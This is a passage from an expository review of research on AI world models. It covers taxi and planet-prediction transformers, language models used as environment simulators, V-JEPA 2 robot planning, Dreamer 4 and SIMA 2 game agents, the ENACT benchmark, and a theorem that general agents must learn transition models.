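The original tests put the model in the difficult situation far more often than training had. The rides used to draw the map had destinations a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 from the goal made up 0.1% of training-like rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but accounted for 57% of the test failures. This might also explain why the comparison with random errors was misleading. A model that has lost track of the taxi's position can keep making turns that would be sensible from a different corner, which distorts a reconstructed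 map more than isolated errors do.

The compression test measured something similar. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection, and the model had the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors occurred later in the rides.

Their diagnosis is convincing but incomplete. When they kept strengthening the correct marker during the tests, the share of rides that stayed on the map rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of detoured rides still failed. Vafa and colleagues also reported similarly incoherent maps for trips drawn from the training distribution, so long trips can't be the whole explanation.

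The finding also applies only to models that learned from random walks. The table gives Beckmann and colleagues' results for the three kinds of training data.

| Training rides | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Typical error when steering by the compass | Rides that stayed on the map | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
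| Shortest routes with altered distances | 17.1% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The models trained on shortest routes could head in the right direction but had learned little of the map, so the original verdict was roughly right for them. Their training data contained only efficient routes, which rarely show what lies down the side streets.

Bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation of its world, since a model can have a good map and lose track of its position on it. A model without a map needs different training data or a different design, while one that loses track of its position might need only practice on long rides. A smaller random-walk model had a comparable map and made errors a third as often. But anyone deciding whether to rely on a model still needs the behavioural tests, because a model with an accurate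 map can still send a passenger down a street that does not exist.

### Orbits without forces

A model may use its map well on the task it learned but not use it when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several.

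In the Othello test, the researchers assign every possible board a 0 or a 1 at random. They train the model further on a small number of games with these labels, then have it label new games. There is no correct answer for a board it has not seen. But if the model represents games by their boards, two different games that lead to the same board should get the same label, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The researchers repeat this with many random labellings and measure how often each happens.

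The transformer that had learned to play Othello gave matching labels to matching boards 70% of the time, no better than a transformer that started with no training, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. Other network designs gained more from their training, but none came close to a perfect score.

The best-known example in the paper concerns planets. Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits from their geometry, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applied to much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

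F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor.

Even with force data from 10,000 solar systems, the model did not learn Newton's law. The researchers took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. The program found five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers instead gave a learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

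The test is somewhat unfair to the model. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. The positions therefore contained very little information about the planet's mass, which the force depends on. Learning from any record, including text, has this limit, because learning to predict the record does not require a model to represent what leaves no trace in it. But the missing information does not fully explain the wrong formulas, since a model that had learned how gravity weakens with distance should have produced formulas that reflected it.

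In Othello and a simpler game, the models tended to group together positions that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They took this as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts for predicting the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, but there it existed alongside an accurate map and made the map more robust. So the grouping alone does not show that a map is missing. The force experiment is harder to dismiss, because the model failed to apply what it had learned to a closely related question, and an agent in a real kitchen faces such questions constantly.

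### Language models as simulators

The taxi and planet models each learned from only one kind of sequence, but a language model is trained on text about ovens, shops and computer errors. Researchers can ask it directly what will happen next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in five text environments in *From Word to World*. In one of them, ALFWorld, an agent moves around a simulated home by typing commands such as "open drawer 1", and the environment replies in text. The others involve science experiments, text adventures, an online shop and calls to software tools. The language model takes the environment's place. Given everything so far and the agent's latest action, it must predict the reply and whether the agent has completed the task.

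Given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly predicted 77% of the household replies and 57% of the shop's replies. Training on recorded interactions raised accuracy considerably. A model with only 7 billion parameters reached 99.9% after 40,000 household episodes. It also reached 98.6% on the science experiments and, with more data, 79% on the shop. The household and science figures benefited from giving the simulator a full description of the environment at the start, including the contents of closed drawers, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have.

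Small errors could also add up, so Li and colleagues let an agent complete tasks inside the simulator and then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's usual success rate. The ratio averaged 0.96 for the household and 0.67 for the shop, where the simulator had to invent search results. When they started the simulator with real search results, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

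The simulators' performance also depended on which agents' behaviour they were trained on. Most of the training data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a fairly competent agent. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker one, did things that GPT-4o seldom did, and the simulator was bad at predicting the results. In the science environment, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the researchers trained a simulator on the same number of episodes from four different agents. Similarly, a simulator trained only on the behaviour of good cooks might fail to predict what happens when someone puts a metal bowl in the microwave, a case where a warning would be useful.

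These simulators improved agents' performance when used with care. In the shop, an agent can't undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 35%, but GPT-4 Turbo did better with two checks than with ten. The 2026 conference version of the paper also reports a 15% gain on the science tasks when an agent learned to predict its environment before learning to act.

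*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) applies the method to the software that agents use at work. The team trained two models on more than 10 million interactions with command lines, code repositories, search engines, phones, web pages and other systems. The models predict in text what the system will show next, such as the error message after a program runs out of memory. For phones and computers, they predict a written description of the screen instead of an image.

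Another language model scored the predictions against what the real systems had shown. The larger Qwen model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it was built from and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. All the models did worst at simulating search engines, where none scored above 38. A search engine's reply depends on what is on the web that day, and a model can't make up for lacking that information by predicting better.

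The Qwen Team then used the simulator to train other agents. When an agent simply practised in it, the agent's score on one test of tool use fell slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the team gave the simulator a detailed starting state and instructions to create particular difficulties, such as incomplete answers and intermittent errors. Agents that practised searching in entirely fictional worlds scored 50.3 on a real search test, up from 34.0, while agents that practised with a live search engine scored 45.6. The simulator for the fictional worlds left full answers out of its search results, so the agents learned to open the pages.

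Practice at prediction also helped agents directly. After the team trained a model only to predict what a system would show next, without using any tools, the model did better on all seven tests of tool use. Its score on a set of command-line tasks rose from 33.3 to 39.6. The predictions it wrote down before acting on these tasks were right 78% of the time, up from 70%. The team links this to a theorem that agents able to reach many goals must have learned a world model.

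### Whether a language model is a kind of world model

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that the dispute between supporters of language models and supporters of world models rests on a false choice, because every language model already is a world model of a restricted kind. A world model, in this account, needs a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a starting point. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the only action is to add a token. The transition function *T* attaches the token *a* to the text *s*:

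T(s, a) = s followed by a

World models in general can have other kinds of states and actions, so language models are a special case.

The definition works but establishes very little. A program that chose every word at random would have the same states, actions and transition function, so it would also be a world model. The transition function also contains no information about the world, since adding "fell" to "the glass" always gives "the glass fell", regardless of what happens to any glass. Dubois concedes this, noting that everything of interest in a language model is in the policy that chooses the next token. The argument therefore depends on evidence about what that policy contains, such as the Othello results.

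Comparing a language model to a world model is more useful if we treat the environment's replies, rather than single tokens, as what the language model predicts. Li and colleagues' simulators estimate the probability of the next reply given the history and an action, which is close to the transition model that planners use. The same network can also act as a policy by predicting the agent's actions instead.

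*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models of the environment from models of the agent and of the two together, and shows why it matters which of these a model has learned. In one example, a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states, but a model that covers only what can happen with a particular agent needs finitely many. A text predictor may similarly predict well with something much simpler than a full model of the world, as long as people keep behaving as they did in its training text. The shortest-route taxi models and the simulator that had seen only GPT-4o both failed when the behaviour changed.

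*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view to Dubois. It argues that predicting tokens and modelling how states change are fundamentally different aims, and that any match between them is fragile and limited to narrow, familiar domains. It is right that the training objective doesn't guarantee a match. But the taxi models all had the same objective, and whether they learned a map depended mainly on the rides in their training data. Describing the match as incidental understates how much the choice of data can control it.

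Dubois also describes steps between today's language models and the systems LeCun favours: predicting several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then the network's own next internal state. Some evidence supports the last step. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi models of the same size, a probe recovered 82% of street connections from the one with ordinary training and 95% from the one that also learned to predict its next internal state.

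All of these steps can still use ordinary text. A model that goes further and predicts the physical results of an agent's actions requires records that pair each action with what followed. Dubois estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with about ten trillion tokens of text. The records have to come from robots, simulators or video because people seldom write such details down.

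## How agents learn from perception and action

In a simple record of an action and its result, a camera films a bowl on a table, a robot's hand pushes the bowl ten centimetres to the left, and the camera films the table again. From enough such records, a network can learn to predict what the camera will see after a movement the robot has not yet made.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of this kind at Meta. An *encoder* E turns each video frame x into a long list of numbers, z = E(x). A *predictor* P receives the encodings and actions so far and outputs a guess at the next encoding. The training program compares the guess with the encoding of the frame that actually came next, then adjusts the predictor to make the difference smaller. For a short clip, the average error is

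loss = (1/T) Σₖ ‖P(z₁, a₁, …, zₖ, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖₁

where aₖ is the action after frame k and T is the number of predictions, 15 in a four-second clip. The double bars mean adding up the absolute differences between the two lists. Each action consists of seven numbers that describe how the robot's hand moved, turned, and opened or closed. (The predictor also receives the hand's current position, which I have left out of the formula.)

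The training data were less than 62 hours of video of people steering a robot arm by remote control. Nobody had to label the task or mark which attempts succeeded, because the model's predictions could be checked against the next frame.

If training could also change the encoder, the encoder could learn to give every frame the same list of numbers. The predictor would then always be right, and the loss would fall to zero without the system learning anything useful. Researchers call this *collapse*. Assran and colleagues avoided it by training the encoder first and then freezing it. They trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. They hid parts of each clip, and a predictor had to supply the encodings of the hidden parts. The right answers came from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training did not adjust to fit the predictions.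 Newer systems can train everything together. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) prevents collapse by pushing the encodings towards a spread-out, bell-shaped distribution.

### Pixels or features

LeCun proposed this design in 2022 and called it a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. Unlike a video generator, a JEPA does not have to generate the next picture. A camera pointed at a soup pot records wisps of steam that nobody can predict and that don't matter to a robot lifting the pot. Training a network to predict pixels penalises it for each wisp it gets wrong, while a JEPA's encoder can leave out the steam and keep the pot's position. Assran and colleagues make the same argument about the leaves on a tree.

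Many current world models do generate pictures. For example, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) produces up to a minute of high-resolution video from one or more images. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), falls between the two approaches. It compresses each frame into a short code and predicts the next code, much as a JEPA does. But another network must be able to redraw the frame from the code, so the code has to keep most of what is visible.

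Leaving out detail is risky because a detail can be hard to predict and still matter. Zhu calls an encoding *control-sufficient* if an agent can make decisions from it that are as good as those it could make from its full history of observations and actions. Whether an encoding is control-sufficient depends on the task. For example, the direction an olive oil label faces matters to a cookbook photographer but not to a home cook. An encoder trained before anyone has stated a goal may already have dropped that detail.

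### Planning towards a picture

To plan with a world model, an agent needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Assran and colleagues gave their robot a photograph of the result they wanted. The encoder turns the photograph into a target encoding, and the planner scores a sequence of H actions by how far its predicted result is from the target:

score(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖predicted encoding after H actions − encoding of the goal photograph‖₁

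The planner draws 800 candidate plans at random, then simulates and scores each one, with lower scores being better. It then draws 800 more that resemble the best of them. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. Because the robot looks again after every action, a small error in one prediction does not ruin the whole attempt.

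The researchers tested the planner in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The table shows success rates over ten trials in one of the laboratories. Cosmos is a video generator that the researchers further trained on the same collection of robot recordings. Octo is a vision-language-action model, which copies demonstrations instead of planning.

| System | Planning time per action | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Move cup | Move box |
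|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 16 seconds | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Cosmos | 4 minutes | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Octo | No planning | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The result favours predicting features, but partly because it is faster. Cosmos took so long to generate video that the planner could try only 80 candidates per round. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting features instead of pixels.

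People also supplied part of the plan. They decided what the robot should do and in what order, and the model worked out how to move the hand. For the task of moving a cup, the robot received three photographs, showing the hand holding the cup, the cup near its destination, and the cup in place. The researchers decided in advance how many steps to allot to each. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner simulated only one action ahead.

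Planning further ahead is difficult because errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With ten choices per step, there are a hundred possible sequences of two actions and ten billion sequences of ten actions. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises LeCun's proposed solution, a hierarchy of models that predict at different levels of detail and over different lengths of time. A higher level might predict that the pot will be in the cupboard a minute from now, while a lower one predicts the hand's next movement.

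*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the earlier results of planning with JEPAs as "promising yet still limited". Later work has made progress. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps Meta's frozen encoder but trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations. Balestriero's LeWAM learns to suggest actions as well as predict their results, so its planner only has to compare sensible candidates. It succeeded on 89.7% of tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2% of long tasks, up from 10.9%.

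The world model is one of six modules in LeCun's full design (LeCun, 2022). The others are a perception module that estimates the current state, an actor that searches for good sequences of actions, a short-term memory, a cost module that computes how undesirable a state is, and a configurator that prepares the other modules for the task at hand. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the configurator as acting once it has been "given a task", so the design relies on something else to supply the task.

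### Practising inside a world model

Even 16 seconds per movement is slow for a robot. Another way to use a world model is to let a policy practise inside it, so that the finished policy can act immediately. Hafner and colleagues used this method to train an agent, Dreamer 4, to collect a diamond in the video game Minecraft, starting with nothing. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players and could not play the real game during training.

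Dreamer 4's world model first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The researchers then added a policy that copied the players and a reward model that predicted when a task had succeeded. Finally, the world model generated imaginary stretches of play, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to earn higher scores.

In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, a late step toward the diamond, in 29%. The researchers also trained Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on images and text, to copy the same players, and it made the pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4's world model was also a better starting point than Gemma 3 when both policies only copied players, although Gemma 3 had learned from far more data. In this game, learning to predict the results of actions prepared an agent better than general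 knowledge from images and text did.

People again supplied the goals. The researchers defined 20 tasks, such as collecting a log, and based the reward for each on events marked in the recordings. They also wrote the list of intermediate tasks that led the agent from its first log to a diamond. Dreamer 4 received each task as a code number, so it could learn how to get a diamond without any information about why somebody might want one.

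### What acting adds to watching

V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 both learned mainly from video. When Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its predictions got 85% of the improvement that the full set of actions brings on one measure of image similarity, and all of it on another. Another version was given actions only for the game's ordinary landscape and saw the game's two other worlds in video without actions. In those two worlds, it still got roughly three-quarters of the full benefit.

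These results fit an argument that LeCun made in Paris in July 2026. As Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports, LeCun said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. But the 100 hours of actions were still important. A model that only watches learns an average over whatever people tend to do:

P(next | history) = Σₐ P(a | history) × P(next | history, a)

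The last term is the transition model, which an agent needs to choose between actions. The term before it describes the habits of the people in the videos. If cooks nearly always turn down the heat when a pot foams up, an agent watching them will learn that foam goes away. But a robot in charge of the pot needs to know what happens if nobody turns down the heat.

Players' habits can also distort a model that receives actions. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 small tasks, such as building a wall of nine blocks, inside several models of Minecraft. In one model, Oasis, large structures that the person had not built appeared after the first few blocks, probably because players who place a few blocks usually place many more. The person completed five tasks inside the best version of Oasis and 14 inside Dreamer 4.

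Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against this kind of error. They hid the current task from the part of Dreamer 4 that predicts the video, so that only actions could directly change its predictions. They also trained that part on ordinary play rather than only successful play, because a model that had seen only successes might predict that any swing of an axe brings down the tree.

Recordings of other people's actions can also mislead an agent about what causes what, and the agent can correct this only by acting. Suppose every cook in the recordings reaches for the dial just before the pot would boil over, and is often too late. Turning the dial then predicts a mess on the stove, and a model could mistake it for the cause. A robot that turned the dial at times unrelated to the state of the pot would soon learn that turning it doesn't cause the mess. Researchers call it an *intervention*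 when an agent sets one thing itself, breaking the usual link between that thing and its causes, and observes what changes. Neither V-JEPA 2 nor Dreamer 4 did this during training, so although they are good evidence that agents need data about actions, they are weaker evidence that an agent has to gather the data itself.

Acting also teaches an agent about its own body. A robot that learns from videos of people may predict a future it cannot bring about, such as fingers peeling an egg when it has only a two-pronged gripper. Zhu describes a partial solution, an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action that led from one observation to the next, but training it still requires some examples of the robot's own actions. Knowledge of the body can be as basic as which direction is "left" for the arm. In V-JEPA 2, the robot's base was often out of the camera's view, so the model could not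 reliably infer that direction from the picture. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

Finally, an agent that acts finds out when its predictions are wrong. It can use this information to make a new plan, as the V-JEPA 2 robot did after every movement. But that robot's model stayed the same, so it could repeat the mistake. To improve, an agent also has to update its model when its predictions fail.

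### A language model that learned to play

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built from a model that already had extensive knowledge from text and images. The team further trained Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on play in ten virtual 3D environments, seven of them commercial games. Like a human player, the agent sees the screen and produces keyboard and mouse commands, with no access to the game's internal data.

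Most of the training data were recordings of people playing the games. In some, the player described their own actions afterwards, while in others one person watched and gave instructions for a second person to carry out. The team preferred the second method for connecting words to actions, because a description written afterwards may not match what the player intended at the time. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples. SIMA 2 then practised in the games by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks that a program could check.

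SIMA 2 completed about 65% of its tasks in the environments it had trained on. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed about 31%, and experienced human players completed a little over 70%. Some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and people did better without the limits, so the human figure understates what people can do. SIMA 2 came closest to human performance at handling objects and was weaker at combat and gathering resources.

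The team also tested Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay, using the tasks that a program could score. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of them and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. The SIMA Team concludes that pretraining on language and images alone does not produce competent action. The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that the models lacked understanding, since someone who has never used a keyboard might fail the same tasks while understanding every instruction.

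The comparison with unmodified Gemini shows what training on play adds to knowledge from text and images. It does not measure the effect of grounding alone, because every version of SIMA 2 started with that knowledge. The comparison with SIMA 1 helps show what Gemini's knowledge contributes, because SIMA 1 also learned from people playing games but learned language only from the notes on those recordings. SIMA 2 had more varied training as well, so Gemini may not explain the whole improvement, but it clearly explains some of the new abilities. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French or emoji, although its play data were in English. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one.

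Older agents that learned everything from play were much more brittle. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues took an agent that had learned the arcade game Breakout by trial and error and moved its paddle to a slightly different height. The agent played far worse, though a person would hardly have noticed the change. The SIMA Team reports that agents trained from scratch generally failed outside the settings they had learned in. An agent can therefore master one game without learning what a paddle is for, and perception and action do not guarantee knowledge that transfers.

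SIMA 2 transferred some of its skill to two games it had never played, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft, where its success rate was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's. It completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. The tests were hard. People new to the games succeeded on their first attempts at roughly 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. Minecraft is a weaker test of transfer for SIMA 2 because Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about it, whereas ASKA came out only in 2024. Although SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, it could also find its way around realistic streets and landscapes that another model, Genie 3, generated as SIMA 2 moved.

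The team then had SIMA 2 learn from its own attempts at tasks in ASKA. Gemini scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and the team trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2's scores rose past 50, the threshold for success, and on some tasks they exceeded those of human players. In a fuller version of this process, Gemini also generated the tasks. Human preferences still shaped the training, because the researchers had written the scoring instructions and adjusted them to agree with people's choices between pairs of attempts.

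After training on play, the model scored 15% lower than the original on a mathematics test, 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a programming test. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, and they are small compared with those of some earlier vision-language-action models, which lost the ability to hold a conversation.

### Putting actions and pictures in order

Games test prediction and motor skill together. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested prediction separately in *ENACT*, using questions that require no movement. They recorded a simulated robot doing 29 household activities and picked out pictures of the moments when something changed, such as a fridge opening or a plate leaving a shelf. In the *forward* task, a model sees the first picture and a list of actions in the right order and has to put the remaining pictures in order. In the *inverse* task, it sees the pictures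 in order and has to sort the actions.

The table shows the percentage of neighbouring steps that OpenAI's GPT-5 and trained human annotators ordered correctly.

| Pictures in the sequence | GPT-5, forward | GPT-5, inverse | People, forward | People, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 94% | 92% |
| 6 | 64% | 69% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 47% | 55% | 95% | 96% |

GPT-5 was one of the two best of the 30 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, and its successors may do much better. People did as well on long sequences as on short ones, while nearly every model got steadily worse as the sequences got longer. In most of its errors, GPT-5 missed a change or reported one that had not happened. It seldom confused one object with another. This suggests that the main difficulty was keeping track of the scene, much as the taxi models had a good map but lost track of where they were on it.

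Almost all the models did better on the inverse task. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that models are better at explaining in words what has already happened than at predicting what an action will look like. The inverse task may also be easier for a model that learned mostly from text, because the pictures are already in order and the model only has to sort short pieces of text. An agent needs the forward skill to plan, and the inverse skill to work out what a person has just done, which is the starting point for working out why.

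The models' errors were also what one would expect from systems that had learned about bodies from pictures taken by right-handed people of ordinary height. They mistook left-hand actions for right-hand ones about twice as often as the reverse. GPT-5 mini did worse when the researchers gave the camera a much wider view than a human eye has, and on the forward task it also did worse when they raised the camera half a metre. Changing the robot's colour or making the pictures more realistic made no significant difference.

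A little evidence suggests that training on embodied data helps. Cosmos-Reason1, a small model trained on such data, did no better than models of similar size on the shortest sequences, but generally did better on sequences of more than five pictures. It still scored well below GPT-5, so size and general training mattered more.

### The order in which animals learn

SIMA 2 learned language before action, as do most vision-language-action models. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the order in nature is the reverse. Animals build models of the world by acting in it, and humans later attach language to those models. On this view, "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" gets its meaning from what a person knows about how far away the cup is, how to grip it and how its owner would feel if it broke.

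Pezzulo and colleagues draw their main evidence from the brain systems that animals use to navigate. In rats, some cells in the hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place, and cells in a neighbouring region fire in a regular grid that covers the floor. Together they form a map that the brain updates as the animal moves. The same regions also seem to handle more abstract information. When rats learned to hold down a lever until a rising tone reached a certain pitch, some of these cells fired at particular pitches, much as they do at particular places. In another experiment, people learned how competent and popular some fictional characters were, and brain scans showed a grid-like signal while they made judgements about those characters. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that higher thought reuses machinery that evolved for moving around.

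This is a reasonable account of how humans acquired concepts, but it does not show that a machine has to acquire them in the same order. SIMA 2 is a counterexample to the strong version of the claim, since learning from text first made it better at learning to act. Pezzulo and colleagues could reply that such systems still have trouble learning continually and adapting to new tasks, and the ENACT results offer some support for this.

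Their evidence also complicates the contrast with AI. They stress that much of the brain's navigation system is in place before an animal has explored anything, and that movement then calibrates it to the surroundings. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons, the neural activity patterns that accompany crawling and turning appear even when researchers hold the animal still. Evolution evidently provides much of this structure in advance. Pretraining on text and video might play a similar role for a machine, although it would supply a record of other creatures' experience rather than a structure that fits the machine's own body.

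Pezzulo and colleagues also suggest training future systems through social interaction, so that their world models include human norms and values. A robot can learn from physical feedback that tipping a pot spills the soup, but it needs the cook's reaction to learn that the cook minds. No experiment described here has tested this suggestion.

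## Why agents that reach many goals need a world model

Engineers built a world model into V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4. Many other agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn which action to take in each situation without a separate part that predicts what will happen next. If model-free agents could do everything people want, AI developers could avoid the hard work of training an accurate world model.

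The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic case for avoiding a world model, most famously in the 1991 essay "Intelligence without Representation". Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, had already summarized the main idea as "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so a robot that senses it often enough doesn't need a copy that may be wrong.

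Brooks's example was Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from desks. No part of its control program sent messages to any other part. One part looked for cans and steered the robot until its arm faced one. The part that controlled the arm began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between them. Because Herbert made no predictions about what would happen next, a person could put a can into its hand, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

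Brooks accepted some kinds of internal model. Another of the robots, Toto, built a map of landmarks as it explored and used the map to find its way. Brooks later accepted "partial models of the world" but rejected explicit representations of goals, in a reply to critics quoted in a historical review that shares the title of the 1991 essay, *Intelligence without Representation*. Herbert's only goal was implicit in its design, so nobody could ask it to fetch a mug instead.

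An agent can sense only the current state of the world. A robot can see whether a drawer is open, but if it has to commit to a plan first, it can't observe how the drawer will behave. Brooks doubted that theory would settle the dispute any time soon, and a theorem that bears directly on it appeared 35 years later.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate transition model of its environment.

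The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the full state and can reach any state from any other through some series of actions. The transition probabilities never change.

A goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent has to reach in order. Each sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether the agent must reach one of them now, at the next step, or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also have more than one acceptable list. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has two acceptable lists of three sub-goals each, so its depth is 3.

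The agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far and picks an action. It doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, d, compares it with the best possible agent:

chance that the agent reaches the goal ≥ (1 − d) × best possible chance

If the best possible robot would reach a goal 60% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to reach it at least 54% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about how the agent learned, how it works inside or whether it is rational.

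Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and observe its choices can work out an estimate, P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

The same is true of every transition, so the agent's choices determine the whole transition model to within this error.

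### Betting on a drawer

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a kitchen drawer latches with probability P each time a robot pushes it. The robot succeeds if it first raises its left arm and the drawer then latches at most 20 times in 50 pushes, or if it first raises its right arm and the drawer then latches more than 20 times in 50 pushes. The robot can't influence how often the drawer latches, so its best strategy is to pick the more probable alternative. Its first movement shows which one it picked, so there is no need to watch the 50 pushes.

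The experimenter then repeats the question with a different threshold, k, in place of 20. If X is the number of times the drawer latches, the best possible chance of success is Pr(X ≤ k) for the left arm and Pr(X > k) for the right. When k is low, a perfect robot raises its right arm. It switches to the left when k reaches the median of X, which is always within 1 of 50P. If the robot switches at k = 25, the drawer latches about half the time.

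An imperfect robot might switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. Suppose P is 0.5 and d is 0.1. At a threshold of 24, the left-arm bet has a 44% chance of success and the right-arm bet has a 56% chance. The robot has to succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible robot, so it needs a success rate of about 50% and can't choose the left arm. At 25 the odds are reversed, so it can't choose the right arm and has to switch at exactly 25.

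The general formula allows for more error than this example because it has to hold for every combination of P, n and d. Each push uses two sub-goals (push the drawer, then get the required result) and raising an arm uses one, so 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101. The table gives the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

| Goal depth | Pushes | Largest error if d = 0.1 | Largest error if d = 0.9 |
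|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless for a probability of 0.5, since no estimate of it can be off by more than 0.5. But with long enough goals, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have learned the probabilities fairly accurately.

Rare events are an exception. If the drawer jams once in a hundred pushes, the formula allows an error of about 0.015 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101. That is larger than the jam's probability of 0.01, so the agent could treat the jam as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need to model only the more common transitions. This is a significant gap in a kitchen, because fires are among the rare events.

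### Agents that care only about the next step

An agent whose goals all concern the next step only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. If the robot's only task is to latch the drawer in one movement, it needs to know that pushing works better than pulling. It would push if pushing worked 99% of the time and pulling never did, and it would also push if the figures were 2% and 1%.

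Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot narrow down any individual transition probability from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. They consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

This exemption explains how Herbert could do well with so little. It had one job, and at each moment it reacted to what its sensors detected. The theorem applies to Brooks's approach only when a robot has to accept many different goals and commit to a course of action before it can see the results.

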